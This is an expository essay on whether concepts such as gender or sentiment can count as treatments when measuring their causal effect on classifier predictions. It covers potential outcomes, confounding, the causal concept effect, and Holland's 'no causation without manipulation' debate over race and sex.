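# Can a concept be a treatment? Well-defined interventions and the "no causation without manipulation" objection

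## What it means to treat a concept as a cause of a prediction

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a text or an image, one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers are too large for anyone to follow their arithmetic, so researchers try to explain their predictions in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of the input that people can name and label, such as the sentiment of a review, the topic of an article, or the gender of the person a text describes. A concept-based explanation reports how much a concept influences the classifier's output, and some researchers want it to report a causal effect, not just a correlation. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) borrows its terms from medical trials, calling the concept the treatment and the model's prediction the outcome. It is less clear whether a concept can be a treatment at all. Statisticians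 and philosophers have disputed the same question about race and sex since the 1980s, often under the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

### A biography and a review

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. Their sample biography begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The classifier receives only the rest, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. Suppose it has to choose between "nurse" and "professor", two of the dataset's labels, and chooses "nurse". The concept of interest is gender, which the words "she" and "Nancy" reveal. More recently, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation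 for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had six language models use these biographies to distinguish attorneys from paralegals, and had another model, Claude Opus, rewrite the subject's gender.

The other example is a restaurant review that a model rates from 1 to 5, and here the concept is sentiment. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate their dataset with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has a rating of 4. They track sentiment separately for food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or unknown, meaning that the review does not mention it. Crowdworkers then rewrote real reviews as they would have read if one aspect of the meal had been different. With a friendly waiter the sample review rates a 5, and with terrible lobster a 2. (These are human ratings. A model under study produces its own rating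 for each version.)

"The effect of gender on this prediction" can mean two different comparisons. The first is between the classifier's output for Nancy Lee's biography and its output for the same text with "he" in place of "she". The second is between its output for her biography and its output for the one she would have had as a man, with whatever education, career and way of describing himself that man would have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguished these two questions. They answered the narrower one by removing first names and swapping the other gender words, which changed the predicted occupation for 5.5%, 12.2% or 4.6% of the test biographies, depending on which of three classifiers they used. They wrote that the broader question has no answer unless one also changes everything else that correlates with gender.

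### Potential outcomes

The usual way to make such comparisons exact comes from the design of experiments. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out a version that he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. It starts with units, the things that can receive a treatment: patients, plots of land, schoolchildren. Each unit u could receive either the treatment t or an alternative c, the control, and so has two potential outcomes. Y_t(u) is the outcome the unit would have under the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome it would have under the control. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between them:

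Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Let the unit be Nancy Lee's biography, let t be "woman" and c be "man", and let Y be the probability the classifier gives to "nurse". If that probability were 0.90 with a woman as the subject and 0.70 with a man, the effect of gender on this prediction would be 0.20.

An effect in this sense is always relative to a stated alternative, a point that Holland thought received too little attention. In the review, describing the lobster as terrible rather than excellent lowers the rating from 4 to 2, but describing it as terrible rather than not mentioning it lowers the rating only from 3 to 2. The phrase "the effect of negative food sentiment" is therefore incomplete without a stated comparison.

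Only one of the two potential outcomes ever happens. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference: nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) on the same unit. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the old one. There are two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that conditions stay the same between trials, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off and conclude that the switch controls the lamp. Or a statistician can give up on the single unit and estimate an average over a population:

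T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c)

Here E is the average over all units. The second form is the useful one because its two averages can come from different units. If we assign units to treatment or control at random, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates T.

A classifier resembles the light switch because its parameters stay fixed after training, so one query doesn't affect the next, and anyone can submit two texts and compare the outputs. (A language model that samples its words at random adds some noise, which averages out over repeated runs.) The missing piece is the second text, whereas in a drug trial it is an outcome. The researcher can get the classifier's output for any text, but doesn't have the version of Nancy Lee's biography that would have existed with gender set to "man". In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021)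 use separate notation for the text and the prediction. X(z) is the text that would have existed had some property taken the value z, and f(X(z)) is what classifier f would have predicted from it, which is easy to compute once X(z) is available.

### Confounding

A researcher might hope to avoid writing new texts by comparing texts that already exist: average the ratings of reviews that praise the food, average the ratings of reviews that criticize it, and subtract. Holland called the result the prima facie causal effect. With S standing for the treatment that a unit in fact received, it is

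T_PF = E(Y_t | S = t) − E(Y_c | S = c)

where the bar means "among units with". In general this differs from T, because the units that received the treatment may have differed from the others to begin with.

An invented example shows how much T and the prima facie effect can differ. Half of all restaurants are good and half are poor. In a good restaurant, 90% of reviews praise the food and 90% praise the service, independently of each other; in a poor one, both figures are 10%. A model ignores food and gives a 5 to any review that praises the service and a 1 to any other. Changing what a review says about the food never changes this model's rating, so T is zero. But reviews that praise the food come mostly from good restaurants, so 82% of them also praise the service, and their average rating is 4.28. Reviews that criticize the food average 1.72. The prima facie effect of food sentiment is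 therefore 2.56 points on a five-point scale, due entirely to differences in restaurant quality. The gap disappears when restaurants of the same quality are compared, because both kinds of review average 4.6 in good restaurants and 1.4 in poor ones.

This is confounding, in which a common cause, here the restaurant's quality, makes a concept and a prediction vary together although neither affects the other. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier for bicycles whose training photographs often show cars too. If editing out the cars leaves the output almost unchanged, cars are not part of the explanation, but a method that relies on correlations can still include them.

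### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model writes down assumptions about what causes what, as a list of assignments with one line per variable. The general form in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) is

X_i := f_i(P_i, U_i)

where P_i stands for the direct causes of X_i and U_i for random noise. For the restaurant reviews a small model could read:

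- R := U_R, the quality of the restaurant;
- F := f_F(R, U_F), the reviewer's sentiment about the food;
- W := f_W(R, U_W), the reviewer's sentiment about the service;
- X := f_X(F, W, U_X), the text of the review;
- Y := m(X), the rating that the model m produces from the text.

The line for X represents the generative process, which turns concept values and everything else into a text. In this example, that process is a person writing.

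An intervention, written do(F = negative), deletes the line for F and puts F := negative in its place. Every other line stays as it was. Restaurant quality still affects the service but no longer affects F, which removes the confounding. The average effect of food sentiment on the rating is then

E[Y | do(F = positive)] − E[Y | do(F = negative)]

and in the invented example it equals zero. Without the "do", the same expression describes the reviews that happen to exist, and it equals 2.56. Goyal and colleagues named the first kind of quantity, for a concept and a classifier, the causal concept effect.

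The answer depends on which arrows the causal model contains. If gender affects which career a person enters, do(gender = man) changes the career too, and the new biography describes a different working life. Career is then a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, and any influence gender has through it counts as part of the effect of gender. Matton and colleagues instead assume that gender and occupation correlate but neither causes the other, so do(gender = man) leaves every sentence about the job unchanged. The two models correspond roughly to the two questions that De-Arteaga and colleagues separated, and they can give different effect sizes for the same classifier and biography.

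### Why a concept is unlike a pill

In a drug trial, the treatment is a single act, such as swallowing a pill. The assignment F := negative only replaces a line in a model, and to carry it out on a real review, somebody has to choose words. "Terrible lobster" would do, but so would a complaint that the lobster was cold or that it made the reviewer ill, and each of these complaints gives the reader and the classifier information beyond the negative sentiment. Abraham and colleagues gave their crowdworkers a goal, such as making the food negative, and left the wording to them.

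Even gender, which English marks with a handful of words, may be hard to edit on its own. Matton and colleagues treat gender as something shown in names and pronouns, and they assume an editor that changes it and leaves the remaining content as it was. In earlier experiments on biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained new classifiers to guess the subject's gender from what was left. On a sample where random guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. Part of the signal came from words like "husband" and "mother". Men and women may also describe themselves differently or specialize in different parts of the same occupation, and it is hard to say which of those differences an edit of "gender" should change.

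Social scientists who study how texts affect readers have the same trouble. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes it as a central finding of that literature that texts bundle several features, which makes the effect of any one difficult to isolate. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce comments that differ in some feature related to civility, a complex concept that many smaller features could affect. They warn that altering one feature is rarely "surgical" because other features of the text tend to change too. Randomly assigning comments to readers can rule out confounding from outside the text, but the comments still differ in more than the intended feature.

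One response is to specify what happens to the rest of the text. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) divides a text X into the attribute of interest, a(X), and everything else. An isolated effect compares the attribute's two values while holding the distribution of everything else fixed. A natural effect lets the rest vary with the attribute as it usually does. If people who dislike the food tend to write longer and angrier reviews, length and anger contribute to the natural effect of food sentiment but not to the isolated effect. Both definitions assume that we can distinguish the attribute from the rest of the text.

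### Three objections under one slogan

In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, a study of bias in exam questions, Suk and Lyu (2026) trace "no causation without manipulation" to Holland's 1986 article. They call it conceptually ambiguous to ask what would have happened to a female test-taker if she had been male. Someone might think so for three separate reasons, and the slogan does not distinguish between them.

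Perhaps nobody can change the supposed cause at all. Holland himself raised this objection to treating race and gender as causes. He classed them as attributes, meaning properties that a unit could not lack and still be the same unit.

People may be able to change an attribute in many ways that have different effects. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) uses obesity as an example. A person can lose weight through exercise, diet or surgery, and the consequences for mortality may be very different, so "the effect of obesity" could refer to several numbers. Holland's objection does not apply here, because people can lose weight and remain the same people.

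Perhaps nobody can change a concept by itself. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) illustrates this with color. An object cannot go from red to blue without also going from a particular shade of red to a particular shade of blue, and it would be odd to call the color a cause of the shade. A review's sentiment may be related to its words in the same way.

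## The causal concept effect and the intervention it assumes

Goyal and colleagues published their definition of the causal concept effect (CaCE) in 2019 and revised the paper in 2020. The formula is simple, but it assumes a lot about what setting a concept involves.

### The definition

The definition starts from a list of concepts, C_0, C_1, …, C_k. Each equals 1 if the image has the concept and 0 if it does not. C_0 is the concept under study, and the others are further things that people could name in the image. A generative process g takes all these values, along with random noise ε that stands for everything the list leaves out, and produces an image I:

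I = g(C_0, C_1, …, C_k, ε)

The classifier f receives only the image and returns f(I), a probability for each class. The causal concept effect is

CaCE(C_0, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C_0 = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C_0 = 0)]

The subscript g means the averages run over the images g would produce. A researcher who controls g can calculate them directly. She draws values for the other concepts and the noise, produces one image with C_0 = 1, and uses the same draws to produce another with C_0 = 0. She runs both images through the classifier, subtracts one output from the other, and averages the differences over many draws.

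The result has one entry per class. With two classes, the entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a single number between −1 and 1 is enough.

In this definition the concept comes before the image. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) contrasts this order with that of concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts from the input and then predict the label from those concepts alone. A concept in a bottleneck model is a score that the network computes from the input, and anyone with access to the network can overwrite it. Changing a concept in Goyal and colleagues' sense requires someone to produce a different image.

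### The effect on a single input

An average can hide a great deal. If adding a car raises a classifier's score for "bicycle" in half of all photographs and lowers it equally in the other half, the CaCE is zero. Abraham and colleagues therefore worked with an individual version, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), because they took the main question to be why a model gave the output it did for an actual input. They wrote it for texts, with u for the background situation that a text came from, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant:

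ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u)

Here x_u is the review the diner wrote, and c′ is the new value of the concept. Fixing u means we compare this review with the one the same diner would have written that evening with a different opinion of the food, not with a review by another customer who disliked it.

The first term is still an average, because the same evening and the same opinion could lead to many different reviews. Abraham and colleagues therefore call the ICaCE a theoretical quantity. In practice, they run the model on one edited review and subtract its output for the original.

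### Setting one concept and leaving the rest alone

Goyal and colleagues assume that an intervention on C_0 is atomic: it sets C_0 and leaves all the other concepts unchanged. They point out that this fails when concepts are mutually exclusive. Suppose the concepts include both "blonde hair" and "black hair". Giving a black-haired person blonde hair necessarily changes "black hair" from 1 to 0. The intervention do(blonde hair = 0) also has a problem, because it removes the blonde hair without specifying what color replaces it.

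One remedy is to merge the mutually exclusive concepts into a single variable with several values, so that they no longer conflict. Abraham and colleagues do this for food sentiment, and Goyal and colleagues do it for color in an experiment on handwritten digits that come in 13 colors. But 13 colors form 78 different pairs, so "the effect of color" is either an average over many comparisons or incomplete until the two colors being compared are named.

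Concepts can also depend on one another without excluding one another, and then "atomic" has two possible meanings. In a structural causal model, do(C_0 = 1) leaves the equation for C_1 unchanged, but if that equation includes C_0, the value of C_1 may still change. Keeping the value of C_1 fixed is a stronger requirement, equivalent to intervening on C_0 and C_1 together. The two readings give the same answer only if C_0 has no influence on the other concepts in the list. That assumption seems safe for a car in the background of a bicycle photograph, but it is much less safe for a person's sex or age.

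### The effect of "male" on a doctor classifier

Goyal and colleagues themselves raise a hard case, the effect of the concept MALE on a classifier that recognizes doctors. A photograph of a man may differ from one of a woman in face, build, hair and clothes, and the word "male" doesn't specify which of these g should change.

An invented example shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a classifier gives the label "doctor" the score

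f = 0.5 + 0.3 × coat

where "coat" is 1 if the person is wearing a white coat and 0 otherwise. The classifier ignores sex completely.

If g changes the person's sex and keeps the clothing fixed, the score does not change, and the effect of "male" is 0. Suppose instead that clothing depends on sex in g, so that 80% of men and 50% of women wear a coat. Under do(male = 1) the average score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74. Under do(male = 0) it is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The effect of "male" is then 0.09, even though the classifier is the same.

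We can't determine from the photographs which of these processes is right. Suppose they come from two archives, one of hospital staff, who all wear coats, and one of people in the street, who never do. If 80% of the men and 50% of the women come from the hospital archive, coats appear at the same rates as before. Here the archive explains the pattern, and changing a person's sex would not move the photograph from one archive to the other, so the effect is 0 again. The classifier, the pictures and the observed difference of 0.09 are the same in both cases, and only the reason more men wear coats has changed.

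Both numbers are useful. An engineer who wants to know whether the network responds to faces should hold the clothes fixed. A hospital that wants to predict how much less often the system will recognize its female doctors needs to include the effect of the coats too. If a report states "the effect of male is 0.09" without describing g, the reader can't tell which of the two effects that is.

The individual effect also depends on what the person would have worn as the other sex. Suppose a man was wearing a coat, and that clothing does follow sex. The coat-wearing rates of 80% for men and 50% for women don't determine whether he would have worn one as a woman. At least 30% of people would wear a coat as a man but not as a woman, since that is the gap between the rates, and at most 50% would, since only 50% would go without one as a woman. So among people who would wear a coat as a man, between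 37.5% and 62.5% would not wear one as a woman. The expected change in this man's score is therefore between −0.11 and −0.19, and even a perfectly run experiment on the average effect would not narrow that range.

### Bars, pasted objects and faces

Goyal and colleagues tested their measure on four sets of images using a variational autoencoder, one of the image generators of the time. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from that code. They also gave it the class and the concept as inputs, so that they could change the concept and keep the code. In one procedure, they drew a random code and generated two images from it, one with the concept and one without. In the other, their version of an individual effect, they encoded an actual image, flipped the concept, and compared the classifier's output on the new image with its output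 on the original.

They compared both with two methods that involve no intervention. One is Holland's prima facie effect, the difference in average output between images with the concept and images without it. The other is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). As Yeh and colleagues describe it, TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples, then computes the share of a class's images for which a tiny step in that direction raises the class score. Because this share is not a change in output, it is not on the same scale as the other figures, and a high TCAV score does not by itself overstate an effect.

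In the simplest dataset, the classifier had to sort colored bars into horizontal and vertical, and the concept was color. A program drew the bars, so the researchers could redraw each one in another color and measure the true effect. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red, the classifier learned to ignore color, and the true effect was 0.00. The plain difference was 0.21, mostly because of the mix of bars. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of red bars are horizontal but only 40% of the others are, so a classifier that uses only orientation will show a difference of about 0.20. When the split was 99% to 1%, the classifier did use color, and the true effect was 0.58. The estimate from random codes was 0.59, while the plain difference rose to 1.00.

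For a more realistic test, the researchers pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of rooms. They chose bathrooms and showers because the classifier confused these two scenes the most. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the object tended to have no measurable effect on the classifier's output. They always used the same object, at the same size and in the same position.

| Images and concept | Share with the concept, by class | Reference effect | Estimate, random codes | Estimate, actual images | Plain difference | TCAV |
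|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces, blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

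The last two rows use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for features such as hair color and glasses. The classifier had to distinguish women from men. Because no program had made these pictures, the researchers could not remake them with different hair. They instead computed the reference effect with StarGAN, another image generator, reputed to change hair color realistically.

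Agreement in these two rows is weaker evidence than agreement in the others, because both generators had to learn from photographs what blonde hair looks like. If both also lengthened the hair or added makeup, they would agree with each other and still overstate the effect of hair color. There is also reason to doubt the reference itself. Goyal and colleagues calculated it by editing actual images. When they tested this procedure with their own generator on data where the true effect was known and the bias was strong, it recovered only about half of the effect (0.30 out of 0.58 for the bars, 0.35 out of 0.69 for the rooms). StarGAN may well do better, but this can't be checked on CelebA because the true effect there is unknown.

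They suggested two checks for cases like this. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and the second adds a meaningless random label, which should have none. Their generator passed both checks on the colored digits: the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. They acknowledged that passing does not prove an estimate is right. For example, a generator that also added a coat to everyone it made male could pass both checks.

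A true value therefore existed only where someone had already defined what changing the concept meant. For the bars, it meant drawing the same bar in another color, and for the rooms, it meant pasting a particular cut-out at a particular spot. These experiments are good evidence that CaCE can correct for confounding once the change has been defined. They don't show how to define it for "male" and "doctor", where the definition is implicit in what the generator learned from its training images.

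### Writing the generative process down

Later researchers have dealt with the dependence on g by making it explicit. Toker and colleagues, who use causal effects as reference values in a benchmark of explanation methods, specify the whole generative process themselves. In their dataset of job applications, a causal model first assigns each applicant a gender, education, work experience and other properties. GPT-4o then turns these values into a personal statement. To find the effect of gender, they change the gender, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement. They hold fixed the random terms in the equations, the applicant's background story and the outline of the text, and they turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's word choice.

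With all of this fixed, each change produces exactly one new text, so the ICaCE needs no averaging. It is exact relative to the process they wrote. They say their causal models are not meant to mirror the world, and they call the resulting texts a silver standard rather than a gold one.

Their process resembles the one in which coats depend on sex. Gender affects whether an applicant counts as qualified only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, which an intervention on gender may also change. A screening model that did not use gender but relied heavily on education could therefore show an effect of gender. That effect would not measure the model's response to the word "she".

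Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, keep the order of concept, input and output but change what they measure. In place of an average difference they use the probability of sufficiency. For a concept z and a predicted label ŷ, both either 0 or 1, it is

P(ŷ_do(z = 1) = 1 | z = 0, ŷ = 0)

This is the probability that adding the concept would have been enough to change the label, given that the input lacked the concept and received the other label. Unlike CaCE, it counts only changes of label, so a change in a score from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't affect it. They tried it on CelebA with a classifier that labels faces as young or old. Among people without gray hair who were labeled young, adding gray hair would have been enough to change the label to "old" with a probability of 0.318. The probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for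 women. Adding glasses was almost never enough (0.002). They concede that their generator, a version of StarGAN, made poorer pictures when it added gray hair, which could explain part of the effect.

They also drop the requirement that all other concepts keep their values. In their causal model, being old makes gray hair and glasses more likely, so an intervention on age can also add either one. The classifier still labeled one woman "young" when the generator only aged her face, but labeled her "old" if she also had gray hair or glasses. For her, the probability of sufficiency was 0.121 when age could affect the other concepts and zero when the researchers treated all concepts as independent. Across everyone the classifier had labeled young, the two assumptions gave nearly the same result (0.972 against 0.966). The difference was larger for the effect of makeup on an attractiveness classifier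 (0.410 against 0.353).

Bjøru and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer the total effect, which includes everything the concept causes. The direct effect, which remains when the other listed concepts are held fixed, depends on which concepts are on the list. In the doctor example, where clothing follows sex, the direct effect is 0.09 when "male" is the only concept listed. Adding "coat" to the list and holding it fixed reduces the effect to 0, although neither the classifier nor the world has changed.

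This is a good argument against reporting a direct effect without the list, but a total effect is only as reliable as the arrows in the causal model. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to set the direction of some of their arrows. They treated age and gender as independent, although the two are correlated in the photographs, because they judged the correlation spurious. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, but admit that the link might instead come from the way the photographs were selected. If selection did produce the link, as in the case of the two archives, the arrow would add an effect that gender doesn't have.

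Even a correct causal graph may not determine an individual effect, as with the man in the coat. Bjøru and colleagues computed the range of values for such effects compatible with their data and graph. The ranges were narrow in their examples, from 0.121 to 0.138 for the woman's age and from 0.401 to 0.442 for makeup. But they warn that the range can run from 0 to 1 when the observed case is unusual, so two models that fit the same data could give opposite explanations.

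Their framework keeps one of the original assumptions in a different form. The listed concepts no longer need to be independent of one another, but they do need to be independent of everything else in the image. Their own generator may not fully meet this assumption. It starts from the complete original photograph, which still contains the concepts' previous values, and they checked that it had replaced those values only by looking at the results. It also learned just two ages, young and old. When it edits another feature of a person who is close to old, it may also make the face a little younger, which may change the classifier's output.

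### Choosing interventions that are easy to carry out

A different response is to choose an intervention that a computer can carry out on any picture. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name the concepts in a photograph and a second model to mark the region each one occupies. A third model erases the region and fills the gap with plausible background. The effect of the concept is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. If the second model can't mark out a region for a concept, *OCCAM* discards that concept.

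This makes the treatment definite, but it means fewer concepts can have an effect. Being male does not occupy a region of the image in the same sense that a beak does, so it can't be erased in the same way. A program could mark out a man and erase him, but that would compare a man with an empty background, and the question about the doctor classifier was how a man compares with a woman.

Deleting one concept can also delete others. One of the photographs shows a macaw, and its concepts include "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw". Erasing the macaw also erases its beak. Russo and colleagues used a language model to summarize the results for this class. According to the summary, the classifier relies more on high-level concepts such as "parrot" and "macaw" than on beaks and eyes, because removing the high-level concepts produced much larger drops. But removing those concepts removes the whole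 bird, so large drops would be likely even for a classifier that used only small anatomical details, provided it used several of them.

The intervention can also take place inside the model. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) uses the name CaCE for the change in output when someone alters the concepts a model predicted from a text. It treats a larger effect as better because all the concepts it considers are relevant to the task. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, add to an existing network a layer in which each concept has its own vector, and train it so that absent concepts have no influence on the output. They state that they measure the effects of these vectors within their own network, not the effects of anything in the input.

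An atomic intervention is possible inside a network even when the concepts are mutually exclusive. One of Rountree and colleagues' tests uses a driving game in which the label is always exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight". Their training procedure replaces the vector of an absent concept with one that represents its presence, and leaves the other vectors as they are. On a left turn, it can therefore switch on "right" while "left" stays on. The network still produces a steering command, so the effect is well defined as a fact about the network, even though the labels don't allow both concepts to be present at once.

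## Whether something that cannot be changed can be a cause

After defining a causal effect in his 1986 article, Holland stated, "as bluntly and as contentiously as possible", that causes are only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments. He and Rubin had once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation" for this restriction, and he repeated it in the article's summary.

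Under the "no causation without manipulation" view, a cause only has to be manipulable in principle. No ethics board would let a researcher make people smoke for thirty years, but each person could have smoked or not smoked, so smoking can be a cause. Ethical and practical obstacles to an experiment only mean that the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Three explanations of an exam result

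Holland compared three explanations of why a student did well on an exam: she is a woman, she studied for it, or her teacher coached her.

Coaching fits Holland's definition of a cause. The teacher could have not coached the student, and saying that she did well because she was coached implies that she would otherwise have done worse. Being a woman does not fit, because Holland classed it as an attribute. He wrote that saying she did well because she is a woman can only mean that women did better than men on this exam.

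Holland found it hard to classify studying as a cause or an attribute. Nobody can make a student study in a way that others could verify. Someone could prevent her from studying, but that would be something done to her, like coaching. Counting the hours she spends with her "nose in book" would only measure a fact about her. Holland thought the dispute over smoking and lung cancer had involved a similar difficulty. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that smoking might only indicate genetic differences between smokers and nonsmokers. His critics replied that cancer rates rise with the amount smoked and are lower among people who quit. Holland thought these critics were treating smoking as something people can do more or less of, and therefore as a cause rather than an attribute.

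His argument about attributes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Something is a cause only if each unit could have been exposed to it and could also have gone without it.
2. No unit could have had a different value of an attribute and still been the same unit.
3. Therefore attributes are not causes.

Holland also put the argument in symbols. An attribute A assigns each unit only one value, so A(u) can be a or b but not both, and the difference Y_a(u) − Y_b(u) is undefined for every unit. But the variable S, which records the treatment a unit actually received, also has only one value per unit, and treatments can still have effects. S differs from A only because S(u) could have been different, so the symbolic version depends on the second premise and can't support it.

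### The role Holland left for race

In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) applied the argument to studies that estimate a "race effect" by regression. He held that race is not a causal variable and that it is a mistake to read these estimates as causal. He wrote that, since he was White, it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black.

He still thought race had a significant role in causal studies, through its statistical interaction with real treatments. An interaction is a difference between groups in the size of a treatment's effect. His data came from a study of tests designed to change the distribution of Black and White test takers' scores. Suppose a new version of a test raises the average score of Black test takers by 6 points and that of White test takers by 2. The treatment is the version of the test, and anyone could have taken either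 version. The interaction is 4 points, and calculating it does not require imagining anyone as a different race.

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, give a medical example. The committee behind the UK's alcohol guidelines reviewed the effects of drinking on men and women separately and concluded that the recommended limits should be the same for both. Drinking was the treatment, so the committee did not have to ask how a particular man would have fared as a woman.

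A researcher could study a classifier in the same way. She could add the same sentence about a doctorate to women's and men's biographies and compare how much the score for "professor" rises in each group. A smaller rise for women would not show that gender was the reason, because the biographies also differ in other ways, such as the specialties they mention.

### Causes beyond human control

One objection to the first premise is that many causes are beyond anyone's control. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, divide the causes that epidemiologists study into events (such as smoking), modifiable states (such as high blood pressure) and fixed states (such as carrying a gene mutation). They point out that earthquakes cause deaths, and that astronomers and geophysicists study many things that nobody could intervene on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation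 and Manipulability* notes that, in recent theories, an intervention has "no essential connection with human action".

These examples refute the slogan if "manipulation" means something people can do. But they are consistent with Holland's premise, because a town destroyed by an earthquake could have been spared and so has two potential outcomes. Holland said explicitly that exposure only has to be possible, whether or not anyone can bring it about.

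Holland objected to defining an effect for something that cannot be changed, because he thought there was no second outcome to define. The economist James Heckman missed this when he charged Holland with confusing the definition of an effect, "a purely mental act", with the practical difficulty of estimating it. Hainmueller quotes the passage in *Causation and Manipulation II*. Elwert, in *Causation and Manipulation III*, described the disagreement more accurately. He agreed with Heckman that an effect can be defined without an experiment, but added that somebody must at least be able to conceive of the alternative world coherently. He suspected that this was what worried the statisticians about gender.

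Fixed states, such as a person's genes, are a harder test. Pearce and Vandenbroucke discuss phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability in people who have certain gene variants and eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Almost everyone eats such a diet, so the genes determine almost entirely who becomes ill, even though the remedy is to change the diet. Without those genes, the same diet would have done no harm, so one trait of a child, the genes, seems to cause another, the disability. This conflicts with the view of the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, quoted by Holland, that it is "epistemological nonsense" to say that one trait of an individual causes another.

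A defender of the first premise can answer that the child does have a second potential outcome, because the child might have inherited different variants. Daniel and colleagues make this point about BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast cancer. No one can yet prevent a person from inheriting such a mutation, but the alternative is clear enough. The person would have the same other genes and the same environment, without the mutation. This answer preserves the first premise but limits the second, because people could then have lacked some of the traits they have had since conception.

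Holland himself supplied a more damaging example. He objected to the hypothesis that achievement in primary school affects the choice of secondary school, because he found it hard to think of achievement as a treatment in an experiment. Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, replies that achievement obviously has this effect, for instance by determining which schools will admit a child. If Holland's framework cannot count achievement as a cause, then it excludes some real causes.

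Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended a broader view in a 2014 commentary, "Race and sex are causes". In a passage that Pearce and Vandenbroucke quote, they distinguish two notions of causation. One is useful for designing a policy to solve a problem, and the other, a historical notion, is often useful for identifying a problem. They saw no reason to force the historical notion into the language of interventions. VanderWeele and Robinson, in *Upon what to intervene?*, agreed with most of the commentary, although it was a response to their own paper. They wrote that they had never claimed that race and sex are not causes, and they thought the commentary was aimed mainly at Rubin, whose comments Holland had echoed. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, also rejects the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and calls it a dogma.

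An imaginary society in Marcellesi's article shows the appeal of the historical notion. It has two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer who sets all wages. The As earn 30% less than Bs in equivalent jobs, although the two groups have the same degrees, experience, skills and work habits. The natural explanation is that an A earns less because she is an A and the employer thinks the work of As is worth less. It also seems true that she would have earned more as a B. To say only that race and wages are associated would leave the gap unexplained. (Holland's allies reply that the cause is the employer's perception of her race, which is a different variable.)

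Daniel and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides by separating the claim that an exposure is a cause of a disease from the claim that it multiplies the risk by, say, 1.2. They write that it would be "very strange" to exclude race and sex from claims of the first kind. But a number like 1.2 is meaningful only if readers roughly agree on what would have been different.

Holland's first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all causes, but it is a reasonable condition for measuring an effect. The causal concept effect used in concept-based explanations is a measurement, so this condition applies to it. A researcher who reports that gender changed a score by 0.20 has to say what the two outcomes were, and can't defend the number by pointing out that some causes are impossible to manipulate.

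### Whether anyone could have had a different race

Marcellesi also asks why anyone should accept the second premise for race. In his 2003 paper, Holland classified variables by whether they could be treatments in an experiment, and he classed race as an attribute because he thought it could not. This reasoning is circular when combined with his 1986 argument that attributes could not be treatments because a unit would not remain the same unit if they changed.

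A state of affairs can be possible even if no possible experiment would produce it. Marcellesi concludes that the slogan should have been "No causation without counterfactual states", which are all the definition of a causal effect requires.

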